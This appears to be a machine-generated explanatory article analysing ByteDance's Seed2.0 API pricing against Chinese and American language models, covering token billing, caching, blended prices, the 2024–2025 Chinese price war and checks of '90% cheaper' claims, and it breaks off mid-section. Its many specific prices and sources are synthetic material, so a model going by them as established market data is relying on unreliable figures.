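# Seed2.0 pricing and price competition among Chinese and Western AI models

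## How AI companies charge for their models

On 14 February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released Seed2.0, a series of AI models that it sells in China as Doubao 2.0. According to ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), the models perform about as well as other leading models at roughly a tenth of the price per token. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models* converts the yuan prices of Seed2.0 Pro, the top version, to about $0.47 per million input tokens and $2.37 per million output tokens.

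AI companies usually price a language model with a pair of numbers like that. Most buyers are developers and companies whose software calls the model through an API (application programming interface), and they pay for what they use. Their bills depend on much more than the two numbers.

### Tokens, input and output

A token is a piece of text that a model handles as one unit, such as a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of three quarters of a word per token, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Each company splits text into tokens in its own way, so the same document can come to more tokens at one company than at another. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models on price, speed and ability, notes in its *Benchmarking Methodology* that prices generally refer to the model's own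 tokens. The same text may therefore cost different amounts on two models with identical list prices.

Input is everything the customer sends, including instructions, documents and the earlier part of a conversation. Output is everything the model generates, and it costs more. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 for input and $30 for output, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 and $12, so output from these models costs five or six times as much as input.

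The gap starts with how the models run. A model can read a whole prompt in parallel, but it writes one token at a time because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. At every step, the chip has to load the model's weights (its trained parameters) from memory, along with stored results for the text so far. Writing speed therefore depends heavily on memory speed, as Lockwood explains in notes on this stage.

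Hosts soften the problem by serving many customers in the same step. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out the simplest case, a single chip with short prompts. Suppose the model has N parameters of p bytes each, the chip reads B bytes and performs C operations per second, and the host handles b requests together. Then

chip-seconds per token = max( pN / (bB), 2N / C )

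The term pN / (bB) is the time spent reading the weights, divided among all b customers. The term 2N / C is the time spent on arithmetic, which must be done separately for each customer. Cost per token falls as b grows until the two terms are equal, at b = pC / (2B). With Erdil's theoretical peak figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (10¹⁵ operations and 3.3 trillion bytes per second, at two bytes per parameter), that is about 300 simultaneous requests. A host serving thirty customers at a time would pay roughly ten times as much per output token as one serving three hundred. Long prompts mostly avoid this extra cost because the chip can process thousands of input tokens each time it reads the weights.

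*The Cost of Context* (2026) found that an output token used about 850 times as much energy as an input token when the serving software vLLM processed 1,000-token prompts. No seller charges anywhere near 850 times as much for output as for input, so electricity alone does not determine the price difference.

### Paying for unseen working

Many current models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The customer usually does not see this text but pays for it at the output rate, because the model generates it token by token like any other output. OpenAI says it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response, depending on the problem.

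A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of a 300-token answer that took 3,000 tokens of reasoning and was billed as about 3,300 output tokens. That would cost 4.6 cents at $14 per million tokens, the output price of GPT-5.2 when Seed2.0 came out, compared with less than half a cent for the visible answer alone.

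Customers can often choose how much reasoning a model does. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five programming tasks. A typical run cost about 12 cents at the lowest thinking effort and 56 cents at the highest, although the price per token was the same. If a model hits its output limit while still reasoning, the customer still pays for the tokens but may get no answer.

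### Discounts and surcharges

At each step of a task, a software agent resends the instructions and files from earlier steps. A provider can store the processed form of that text and reuse it. The provider then charges a fraction of the normal input price for the part of a request that matches stored text, which is called a cache hit. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, enabled this for all its customers in August 2024 at $0.014 per million tokens, according to Willison's *DeepSeek API introduces Context Caching on Disk*.

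Anthropic's scheme has more parts. According to its *Pricing* page at the start of December 2026, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price. A later cache hit costs a tenth of the input price on most models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2, the company's flagship. In the page's example, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs $0.58. If 40,000 of the input tokens are cache hits, the total drops to $0.428. The input charge falls by three quarters, from $0.20 to under $0.05, while the charges of $0.30 for output and $0.08 for running time do not change.

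Caching therefore makes output a larger share of the bill. In Smékal's runs, where the cache hit rate was 96.3%, output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost.

Some sellers also charge by length band, with one price for short prompts and a higher one for long prompts. There is a technical reason, in that the work of relating every token to every other grows with the square of the prompt's length. *The Cost of Context* found energy per input token flat up to about 32,000 tokens on well-optimised software, and rising after that. But sellers draw the line in very different places:

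- Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 above that. The higher rate covers the entire request, so one extra token raises the cost of reading the prompt from one cent to five.
- GPT-5.5 cost $5 for input and $30 for output below 272,000 tokens, and $10 and $45 beyond, in OpenAI's *Pricing* of September 2026.
- Anthropic's larger current models have no bands at all.

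Prices can depend on how quickly the customer needs the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge half price for batch jobs, where the customer submits many requests together and can wait for the results. Fable 5.2's fast mode costs $16 for input and $80 for output, twice the standard rate.

Prices can also depend on the time of day. In DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* list, published in early September 2026, rates are halved outside peak hours, which are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays. Zhou (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, an English adaptation of reporting by the Chinese outlet LatePost, explains that the lower rates relieve peak congestion and bring in revenue from machines that would otherwise sit idle. DeepSeek had tried a night discount on its older V3 and R1 models for much the same reason, when daytime demand was straining its servers, Chen reported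 in the South China Morning Post.

### One number for two prices

Comparing models by two prices at once is awkward, so analysts often merge them into a blended price. The common formula assumes three input tokens for every output token:

blended price = (3 × input price + 1 × output price) / 4

Pulse, an index of token prices, describes this ratio as a convention for readability that doesn't represent any particular workload. Two invented models show how much the ratio matters. Model A costs $1 for input and $8 for output, while Model B costs $2 for input and $4 for output. In the row with cache hits, each model's price for a hit is a tenth of its input price.

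| Mix of tokens | Model A, per million | Model B, per million | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading-heavy: 9 input, 1 output | $1.70 | $2.20 | A |
| Usual blend: 3 input, 1 output | $2.75 | $2.50 | B |
| Writing-heavy: 1 input, 3 output | $6.25 | $3.50 | B |
| Agent-like: 7 cache hits, 2 input, 1 output | $1.07 | $0.94 | B |

Models A and B both cost $2.40 at four input tokens per output token. A is cheaper above that ratio and B below it. A law firm that feeds in long contracts and wants one-line answers would therefore pay less with A, even though B has the lower blended price as usually calculated.

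The agent-like and reading-heavy rows both have nine input tokens per output token, but B is cheaper in the agent-like row. Discounted cache hits reduce the input bill so much that the output price determines which model costs less. Artificial Analysis now uses this 7:2:1 mix instead of its earlier 3:1 mix, so its blended prices from different dates may not be comparable.

According to ByteDance, the largest share of requests to its models involves documents, charts and other unstructured material, and businesses want "heavy reading and deep thinking". Because the reading counts as input and the thinking as output, this work is neither clearly input-heavy nor clearly output-heavy.

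### What "90% cheaper" measures

A list price is the published rate per million tokens, but published rates need checking because some are promotional. Anthropic states in its rate card that a promotional price is not a list price, while OpenAI put a promotional rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in the ordinary column of its September table and mentioned the promotion in a note underneath.

The effective price is what a customer pays per million tokens after accounting for cache hits, discounts and time-of-day rates. It can differ greatly from the list price. On DeepSeek's early September pricing page, fresh input to the V4-Pro model cost $1.32 per million tokens on a weekday morning in Beijing. A customer using the model at night, with nine tenths of the input coming from the cache, would have paid under 9 cents per million, a fifteenth as much.

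The cost of a finished task depends on the price per token, how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) calculates it by multiplying the token cost of one attempt by the expected number of attempts. Higher token use alone can outweigh a lower price per token. In *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026), the same 80,000 judgments cost $77.54 with Anthropic's Sonnet and $234.93 with Alibaba's Qwen. Reasoning made up 70 to 90% of Qwen's output and almost none of Sonnet's.

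The headline of Gulf News' *What is Doubao 2.0?* called the new model "90% cheaper than GPT-5.2", referring to list prices. ByteDance's launch post also refers to token pricing. Baptista's (2026) Reuters report, *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'*, attributed to the company a tenfold cut in "usage costs". This is a bigger claim, because a model with a tenth of the token price saves users no money if it needs ten times as many tokens.

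List prices are still useful for a first comparison of many sellers. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy economics of AI, found that American output prices were about 3 to 30 times higher than Chinese ones in April 2026. The paper notes that the prices in its table are not adjusted for quality, speed, caching, batch discounts, promotions or exchange rates.

### The sellers, and what open weights change

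Five Chinese companies matter most here. ByteDance sells its Seed models through Volcano Engine, its cloud business in China. Alibaba makes the Qwen models and also runs a large cloud. DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of Kimi) and Zhipu (maker of GLM, and known abroad as Z.ai) are younger companies built around their models. The American sellers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). According to Zhou, DeepSeek sets its prices by adding a profit to what it costs to run a model, while most other Chinese makers look first at rivals' performance and prices and then decide where to set their own.

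A company that releases an open-weight model does not control the model's price, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The July 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, for example, is a 167-gigabyte download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Willison, 2026). Other companies can host the model and compete for the same customers. In June 2026, Tencent Cloud cut its prices for DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5%, Zhou reports. A large enough user can also rent chips and run the model itself, paying by the hour instead of by the token.

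Competition of this kind tends to hold prices near the cost of the hardware. Erdil compared 2024 prices with his model of costs and estimated that hosts of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models charged less than twice what the chips cost to rent. Open models may also hold down the prices of closed ones. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calls open reasoning models an implicit price ceiling. It reports that reasoning models went from 83 times the price of ordinary models to about half their price within two quarters, and attributes the drop to DeepSeek's open-weight R1. R1 was probably not the only cause, but open models could plausibly have this effect, since a customer who can get similar work from any of a dozen hosts has little reason to pay a large premium.

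A host can be cheaper than its rivals on some prices but not others. APIYI's *DeepSeek Peak-Tier Pricing Is Now Live, Plus Two BytePlus-Relayed Legacy Snapshots* (2026) describes an older version of V4-Flash that the reseller offered through BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud business outside China. This version cost less than DeepSeek's own service for input and output but more for cache hits. An agent that gets nearly all its input from the cache could therefore cost more to run at the host with the lower input and output prices.

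Seed2.0 is not open-weight. ByteDance published a technical description, but the Hugging Face page for the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) does not link to a downloadable model. Other hosts cannot offer Seed2.0 for less than Volcano Engine does, so ByteDance can set the price freely until customers switch to another company's model.

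## 2024 and 2025: the price war in China before Seed2.0

ByteDance began selling its Doubao models to businesses on 15 May 2024. At the launch in Beijing, Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, quoted a price for the top version, Doubao Pro, of 0.0008 yuan per 1,000 prompt tokens, or 0.8 yuan (about 11 US cents) per million. ByteDance claimed that Doubao cost 99.8% less than OpenAI's GPT-4, according to South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance launches low-cost Doubao AI models for enterprises* (2024). Within a week, several of China's largest technology companies had cut their prices.

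### The cuts of May 2024

DeepSeek cut prices before ByteDance did. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* traces the price war to DeepSeek's V2 model, released on 6 May at ¥1 per million input tokens and ¥2 per million output tokens. The search company Baidu was charging ¥120 for its best model at the time. The table below lists the main price moves per million tokens, using figures from KrASIA, Lim (2024) in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*, and 吴 and 崔 (2024) in *大模型为何纷纷降价*, an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

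| Date | Company and model | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek V2 | new model | ¥1 input, ¥2 output |
| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | ¥5 | ¥1 |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao Pro | new to the market | ¥0.8 input |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | ¥20 input, ¥20 output | ¥0.5 input, ¥2 output |
| 21 May | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | – | free |
| 22 May | iFlytek Spark | – | ¥21 input |
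| May | Tencent Hunyuan-standard | ¥10 input, ¥10 output | ¥4.5 input, ¥5 output |

About four hours after Alibaba's cut, Baidu announced free access to two of its lighter models, but not to Ernie 4.0. The price that iFlytek, a speech-technology company, advertised as a cut was still 26 times Doubao Pro's. Alibaba's cut of "up to 97%" applied to Qwen-Long's input price, while the output price fell by 90%. 吴 and 崔 noticed that input prices generally fell further than output prices across the industry.

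The discounts ByteDance claimed depended on which models it chose for comparison. Its claim that Doubao Pro was 99.8% cheaper than GPT-4 implies that GPT-4 cost 500 times as much, or around ¥400 ($55) per million tokens. OpenAI already had a cheaper model, GPT-4o, which China Innovation Watch put at about ¥35 for input and ¥100 for output. GPT-4o's input price was 44 times Doubao Pro's, which made Doubao Pro 98% cheaper for input.

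ByteDance also claimed that its price was 99.3% below the industry average. According to Pandaily's *ByteDance Released DouBao Large Model*, that figure was based on a typical price of ¥0.12 per 1,000 tokens, or ¥120 per million. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024) gives this as the price of Alibaba's top Qwen model, and Baidu charged the same for Ernie 4.0. So the "average" was the price of expensive domestic flagships. Doubao Pro's input was 20% cheaper than that of DeepSeek V2, which had been on sale for nine days.

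Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the start-up 01.AI, kept the price of its Yi-Large model at ¥20 per million tokens and said the company would not match the price cuts. Fu Sheng, chairman of the software company Cheetah Mobile, wrote that the cuts more or less forced model start-ups to find another business.

### Cloud customers or cheaper technology?

Tan said that better technology had made ByteDance's prices possible, and that the company was not just subsidising customers at a loss to gain revenue. 吴 and 崔 offer some support for this, writing that model makers had found ways to use their chips more fully and that those with large public clouds could spread their costs over many customers.

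Zhang Yi, chief executive of the Chinese research firm iiMedia, told the two reporters that commercial motives mattered more. In his view, no company had a decisive technical lead, so they were all competing for time. Low prices bring users, he argued, a large user base attracts investment, and investment determines who survives. He compared the competition to the search engine business twenty years earlier.

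The cloud companies had a more direct motive, since a business that uses a model on Alibaba's cloud may well buy storage and computing there too. KrASIA described models as a "storefront" for those other services. Mo and Baptista's Reuters article, *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models*, treated the cuts as part of a price war in cloud computing, and Wallstreetcn called them a land grab. Lim points out that Alibaba, Tencent and the online retailer JD were already undercutting each other on ordinary cloud services.

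For Alibaba and Baidu, the timing fits the commercial explanation better. The cost of running Qwen-Long can hardly have dropped by 97% in the six days after ByteDance's launch, and no technical improvement brings a cost to zero. But Alibaba didn't necessarily sell at a loss, because its old price may have been far above cost. The cloud explanation fits DeepSeek less well, because DeepSeek had no general cloud business to promote. KrASIA reported that its owner, the investment fund High-Flyer, could earn a gross margin above 70% when its servers were fully used.

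In *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云*, a report by the research firm Gartner, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2024) expected the price cuts to have very little effect on companies in the short term, because businesses had few ways to deploy the models and were still at an early stage of adopting them. Over a longer period, they expected cheaper models to lead companies to move AI work from their own machines to the cloud.

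ByteDance's models processed 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024 and 4 trillion in December. The research firm IDC estimated that Volcano Engine had 49.2% of China's public-cloud market for model services by the first half of 2025, according to datayuan's *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿*. Price was probably only part of the reason for this growth, since ByteDance also had China's most popular chatbot, whose traffic may be included in the token count.

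It is unclear whether any Chinese regulator objected to companies selling below cost. 吴 and 崔 mention fears of vicious competition, worse service and less spending on research, but attribute them to unnamed people and describe no official action. Any case would have required proof of what a token cost to serve, and Tan said publicly that ByteDance's prices did not rest on subsidy alone.

### Vision models and DeepSeek's R1

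On 18 December 2024 ByteDance introduced a Doubao model that could interpret images, at ¥3 per million tokens. This was 85% below the industry average, which implies an average of about ¥20. The model was new, so the 85% was not a cut to an existing price, as the headline of The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* suggests. One yuan paid for up to 284 high-definition images, so each image counted as roughly 1,200 tokens. On 31 December Alibaba cut the price of its own vision model, Qwen-VL, by 85%. This was its third round of cuts in 2024, after those in May and September, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech giants continue to slash prices of LLMs*.

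Some prices went up. DeepSeek launched V3, the successor to V2, on 26 December 2024 at a promotional price of ¥1 for input and ¥2 for output. It raised these prices to ¥2 and ¥8 on 9 February 2025, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek-V3 ends promotional pricing, updates API service rates* (2025). The blended price rose from ¥1.25 to ¥3.50.

During that promotion, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that it described as equal to OpenAI's o1. In its English announcement, DeepSeek (2025) priced a million tokens at $0.55 for input, $2.19 for output and $0.14 for cache hits. The Chinese announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, lists ¥4, ¥16 and ¥1. Alibaba also hosts R1, and Alibaba Cloud's *deepseek-r1* page lists the same input and output prices in yuan before promotions.

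R1 was very cheap by American standards but fairly expensive for China. Its blended price was 96 cents, while OpenAI's o3, also a reasoning model, launched that spring at $10 for input and $40 for output, or $17.50 blended. In China, R1's blended price of ¥7 was twice that of V3 after the February increase. The price war had been over non-reasoning models, and reasoning models still cost more.

Little direct evidence shows what buyers expected to pay after R1, but Chinese sellers treated its price as a reference point. ByteDance charged the same blended ¥7 for its own reasoning model, Doubao 1.5, and later compared that model's replacement with R1 in its advertising. Sacra's *Quality per Dollar Squeezes MiniMax*, a research note for investors, credits R1 with pushing rivals to cut token prices or release their weights, but doesn't separate R1's influence from the price competition already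 under way.

### Doubao 1.6 and the price of ¥2.6

ByteDance released Doubao 1.6 on 11 June 2025 with a new pricing scheme based on the length of the input. A token cost the same whether or not the customer turned on deep reasoning or sent images, 周 (2025) reported for Securities Times in *使用成本降至三分之一 字节大模型战略升级*. 周 gives the rates for the shortest of the three length bands, which businesses used most, and the reseller OhMyGPT lists the rates for the other two in *ark-doubao-seed-1.6-250615*.

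| Input length | Input, per million | Output, per million | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32,000 tokens | ¥0.8 | ¥8 | ¥2.6 |
| 32,000 to 128,000 | ¥1.2 | ¥16 | ¥4.9 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | ¥2.4 | ¥24 | ¥7.8 |

ByteDance advertised a starting price of ¥2.6 per million tokens, 63% below the ¥7 that it quoted for both Doubao 1.5 and DeepSeek R1, The Standard reported. Neither number appears on a price list, but both are blended prices:

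Doubao 1.6: (3 × ¥0.8 + ¥8) / 4 = ¥2.6

DeepSeek R1: (3 × ¥4 + ¥16) / 4 = ¥7

The 63% is an average of two discounts. Doubao 1.6 was 80% cheaper than R1 for input and 50% cheaper for output, so the saving depended on the ratio of input to output tokens. A 500-token question with 4,000 tokens of reasoning and answer would cost ¥0.032 with Doubao 1.6 and ¥0.066 with R1, a saving of 51%. For prompts between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, both models charged ¥16 per million output tokens, and only the input was cheaper with Doubao 1.6.

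Comparing Doubao 1.6 with R1 also overstated the savings for customers who left reasoning off. They could have used DeepSeek's V3 at a blended price of ¥3.50, and Doubao 1.6 was 26% cheaper than V3.

Reasoning no longer cost more per token, but it still used more tokens. Volcano Engine found that deep reasoning improved results by 31% on average, but customers used it only 18% of the time because it made the model slower and more expensive. In autumn 2025 the company therefore added four levels of reasoning to Doubao 1.6. By its own measurements, the low setting used 77.5% fewer output tokens than the earlier reasoning mode with no loss of quality. The 4,000 tokens in the example above would fall to 900, and the output charge would fall from ¥0.032 to about ¥0.007. With list prices unchanged, this would save more than the advertised price cut did.

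### Prices at the end of 2025

When Doubao 1.8 came out on 18 December 2025, ByteDance's models were processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day, according to Pandaily's *Volcano Engine Releases Doubao Large Model 1.8* (2025). A third-party copy of Volcano Engine's documentation, *doubao-seed-1.8 对话模型*, shows the same rates as for Doubao 1.6 in all three bands, with cache hits at ¥0.16. It also lists a lower output rate of ¥2 in the shortest band for answers of up to 200 tokens, which suits businesses that use the model to label or sort text.

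In September 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp and cut its input price from ¥4 to ¥2 and its output price from ¥12 to ¥3, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek's New Release! API Costs Slashed by Over 50%*. This lowered its price by the usual blend from ¥6 to ¥2.25, below the ¥2.6 for ByteDance's Doubao. Doubao charged less for input but more for output, so it was still cheaper for work with more than about four input tokens per output token. The finished V3.2 replaced the experimental version shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November.

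DeepSeek's price cut for V3.2-Exp is the clearest case in 2024 and 2025 of a company passing on lower costs. The model relates each token only to selected parts of the earlier text, so long prompts take much less computation. The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent* cites DeepSeek's technical report, which puts the cost at 128,000 tokens about 3.5 times lower for input and six to seven times lower for output. DeepSeek halved its input price and cut its output price by 75 percent, making the larger cut where its costs had fallen more.

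American prices both rose and fell during 2025. On 10 June, the day before Doubao 1.6 came out, OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%, to $2 for input and $8 for output. Willison (2025) noted that the model itself had not changed and that an OpenAI employee credited work on the software that runs it. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today* pointed to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been much cheaper at similar performance. OpenAI seems to have been matching Google, though R1 may have contributed. The new blended price of o3 was $3.50, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's $3.44 on shorter prompts and still more than three times R1's.

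Anthropic cut its Opus price by two thirds on 24 November 2025, when it released Opus 4.5 at $5 for input and $25 for output. The previous Opus cost $15 and $75. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, called the new price "a big relief" and compared it with OpenAI's and Google's prices, which were still lower.

The saving could be larger than the list price indicates. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that at medium effort the model used 76% fewer output tokens to match Sonnet 4.5's best score on a software engineering test. Output that cost $15 from Sonnet would cost $6 from Opus, even though Opus had a higher price per token.

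Other flagships became more expensive. Gemini 3 Pro cost $2 and $12 for shorter prompts, up from $1.25 and $10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at $1.75 and $14, cost 40% more per token than GPT-5.1. The table below lists the resulting prices, with Doubao's converted at the rate Yicai Global (2025) used for Doubao 1.6.

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
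| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | $0.28 | $0.42 | $0.32 |
| Doubao 1.8, up to 32,000 tokens | $0.11 | $1.11 | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-Max, up to 32,000 tokens | $0.86 | $3.44 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.1 | $1.25 | $10 | $3.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, up to 200,000 tokens | $2 | $12 | $4.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 | $4.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3 | $15 | $6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 | $25 | $10 |

Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, cost about four times as much as Doubao 1.8. Alibaba Cloud now also charged by length band, with the same first two thresholds as Doubao, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Doubao 1.8 already cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5.1 and a thirteenth as much as GPT-5.2. Two months later, Seed2.0 Pro cost more per token than Doubao 1.8, at about $0.47 and $2.37.

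## February 2026: Seed2.0's price list and the claims made about it

The $0.47 and $2.37 reported for Seed2.0 Pro are averages, and no request was charged at exactly those rates. Volcano Engine priced Seed2.0 by prompt length, as it had Doubao 1.6 and 1.8. On launch day, *字节跳动发布豆包大模型2.0,主打真实世界复杂任务执行力* (心月, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, listed Pro's price for prompts of up to 32,000 tokens as ¥3.2 per million input tokens and ¥16 per million output tokens.

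### The list

The table shows the February prices per million tokens. The dollar figures use a rate of ¥6.9 to the dollar, about the rate in CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026), published in early March.

| Version | Prompt length | Input | Output | Cache hit | Input and output in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Up to 32,000 | ¥3.2 | ¥16 | ¥0.64 | $0.46, $2.32 |
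| Pro | 32,000 to 128,000 | ¥4.8 | ¥24 | ¥0.96 | $0.70, $3.48 |
| Pro | 128,000 to 256,000 | ¥9.6 | ¥48 | ¥1.92 | $1.39, $6.96 |
| Lite | Up to 32,000 | ¥0.6 | ¥3.6 | ¥0.12 | $0.09, $0.52 |
| Lite | 32,000 to 128,000 | ¥0.9 | ¥5.4 | ¥0.18 | $0.13, $0.78 |
| Lite | 128,000 to 256,000 | ¥1.8 | ¥10.8 | ¥0.36 | $0.26, $1.57 |
| Mini | Up to 32,000 | ¥0.2 | ¥2 | ¥0.04 | $0.03, $0.29 |
| Mini | 32,000 to 128,000 | ¥0.4 | ¥4 | ¥0.08 | $0.06, $0.58 |
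| Mini | 128,000 to 256,000 | ¥0.8 | ¥8 | ¥0.16 | $0.12, $1.16 |

Seed2.0 Code, the programming version, cost the same as Pro for prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, according to the price guide *豆包 API*. ByteDance's older coding model, Doubao-Seed-Code, cost ¥1.2 and ¥8.

The rates for longer prompts come from the reseller 302.AI, whose pages *doubao-seed-2.0-pro* (2026), *Doubao-Seed-2.0-lite* (2026) and *doubao-seed-2.0-mini* (2026) list the official prices in dollars, at about ¥7 to the dollar. Two of these figures are almost certainly misprints. The first is Lite's lowest input price, listed as $0.86, which XAI Router's *Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite* lists as ¥0.6, or less than 9 cents. The second is Mini's output price for the longest prompts, listed as $0.115, the same as the input price. The table uses ¥8 instead, because Mini's other rates double from one band to the next.

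The higher rate applies to the whole request, including the answer, as with Claude Haiku 5.5. With Pro, one token past 128,000 would have doubled the cost of the prompt, from ¥0.61 to ¥1.23.

A cache hit cost a fifth of the input price. Customers also paid to keep text in the cache, at ¥0.017 per million tokens per hour according to XAI Router's *Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro*. Each hit with Pro saved ¥2.56 per million tokens, enough to store them for about six days. A hit with Mini saved only ¥0.16, enough for about nine hours, so a customer who used the same document with Mini once a day would have paid less by resending it each time.

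Speed also affected the price. *豆包 API* lists batch jobs at about half the normal rate for some Seed models, and low-latency service for Pro at three times the normal rate. Low-latency service for Pro would therefore have cost ¥9.6 and ¥48 even with a short prompt.

### How ByteDance got to $0.47

The Decoder published the same prices that ByteDance gives in the *Seed2.0 Model Card*, including ¥3.41 for Pro's input and ¥17.04 for its output. The card describes each figure as "a single representative price" and gives no formula. But a weighted average of the three length bands produces exactly these numbers:

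0.90 × ¥3.2 + 0.09 × ¥4.8 + 0.01 × ¥9.6 = ¥3.41

0.90 × ¥16 + 0.09 × ¥24 + 0.01 × ¥48 = ¥17.04

The same weights also reproduce the card's four yuan figures for Lite and Mini, and dividing all six yuan figures by 7.2 gives the card's dollar prices. These matches seem unlikely to be a coincidence.

The weights are probably ByteDance's estimate of how much of its traffic falls into each band. If they are shares of tokens, the average is fair. If they are shares of requests, the average is too low, because a long request contains many more tokens than a short one. For example, if prompts average 8,000 tokens in the shortest band, 64,000 in the middle one and 192,000 in the longest, the shortest band has 90% of the requests but only 48% of the input tokens, and the average input price is about ¥4.6.

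The exchange rate also flattered Seed2.0 slightly. At ¥6.9 to the dollar, ByteDance's averages come to $0.49 and $2.47.

### A tenth of whose price?

ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* says that Seed2.0's token pricing was "roughly an order of magnitude lower" than that of frontier models with comparable performance. Readers can easily check the claim against the American prices in the table beside it. The next table here shows how much less Seed2.0 Pro cost than four American models, for short prompts and for a prompt of 150,000 tokens.

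| Compared with | Short prompt: input | Short prompt: output | 150,000 tokens: input | 150,000 tokens: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 ($5, $25) | 91% | 91% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 ($3, $15) | 85% | 85% | 54% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro ($2, $12) | 77% | 81% | 30% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 ($1.75, $14) | 73% | 83% | 20% | 50% |

The claim holds for Opus 4.5, the most expensive of the four, when prompts are short, but not for GPT-5.2. ByteDance's averages give the same savings of 73% on input and 83% on output, so no mix of fresh input and output could make Pro 90% cheaper than GPT-5.2. At the usual blend, Pro cost $0.93 and GPT-5.2 $4.81, a saving of 81%.

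ByteDance's claim that it cut costs by an order of magnitude is easier to defend than Gulf News's headline, "90% cheaper than GPT-5.2". GPT-5.2 cost 3.8 times as much as Pro for input and 6 times as much for output. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, both figures are ten, but "90% cheaper" means that GPT-5.2 cost ten times as much. The headline may have come from combining two statements. In Baptista's report for Reuters, one sentence describes ByteDance as matching GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and also cutting costs by an order of magnitude, and a reader could easily take the second part as a comparison with those two models.

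Pro would have had to cost about ¥1.2 for input and ¥9.7 for output to be 90% cheaper than GPT-5.2. ByteDance's previous model, Doubao 1.8, cost less than that, at ¥0.8 and ¥8, so the headline would have been true of it. Seed2.0 Pro narrowed the price gap between ByteDance's best model and GPT-5.2 from about thirteenfold to about fivefold at the usual blend.

Long prompts make a bigger difference than any of this. ByteDance charges higher rates for longer prompts, while the card lists a single price each for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. Processing a contract of 150,000 tokens, with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, would cost ¥1.68 (about 24 cents) with Pro and about 33 cents with GPT-5.2. Pro would therefore be only 27% cheaper for the kind of "heavy reading" that ByteDance said its customers wanted. If a customer could split the contract into five pieces and still need only 5,000 tokens of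 output in total, Pro would cost ¥0.56. Splitting wouldn't work for some questions, such as whether one clause contradicts another.

Caching also narrows the gap on input. Anthropic usually charges a tenth of its input price for cached tokens, while ByteDance charges a fifth, so a million cached tokens would cost $0.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.09 with Pro, a saving of 81%. For a typical agent, though, Pro's total cost is still about a tenth of Opus 4.5's. With seven cached input tokens and two fresh ones for every output token, Pro costs $0.39 per million tokens and Opus 4.5 costs $3.85, before any charge for storing the cached text.

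The size of Seed2.0's discount depends on which American model it is compared with. ByteDance's card also lists two smaller American models, GPT-5 mini at $0.25 for input and $2 for output, and Gemini 3 Flash from $0.50 and $3. Seed2.0 Pro cost more than GPT-5 mini on both rates and only a little less than Gemini 3 Flash on input. Pro therefore cost about as much as a small American model, and it offered a tenfold saving only to buyers who would otherwise have paid for Opus. Lite is the more natural rival to GPT-5 mini, and its blended price was 72% lower.

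### Cheaper than DeepSeek?

The web address of the Gulf News article contains a second claim, that Doubao 2.0 was cheaper than DeepSeek. The published headline has "challenging DeepSeek" instead, and the article gives no DeepSeek price.

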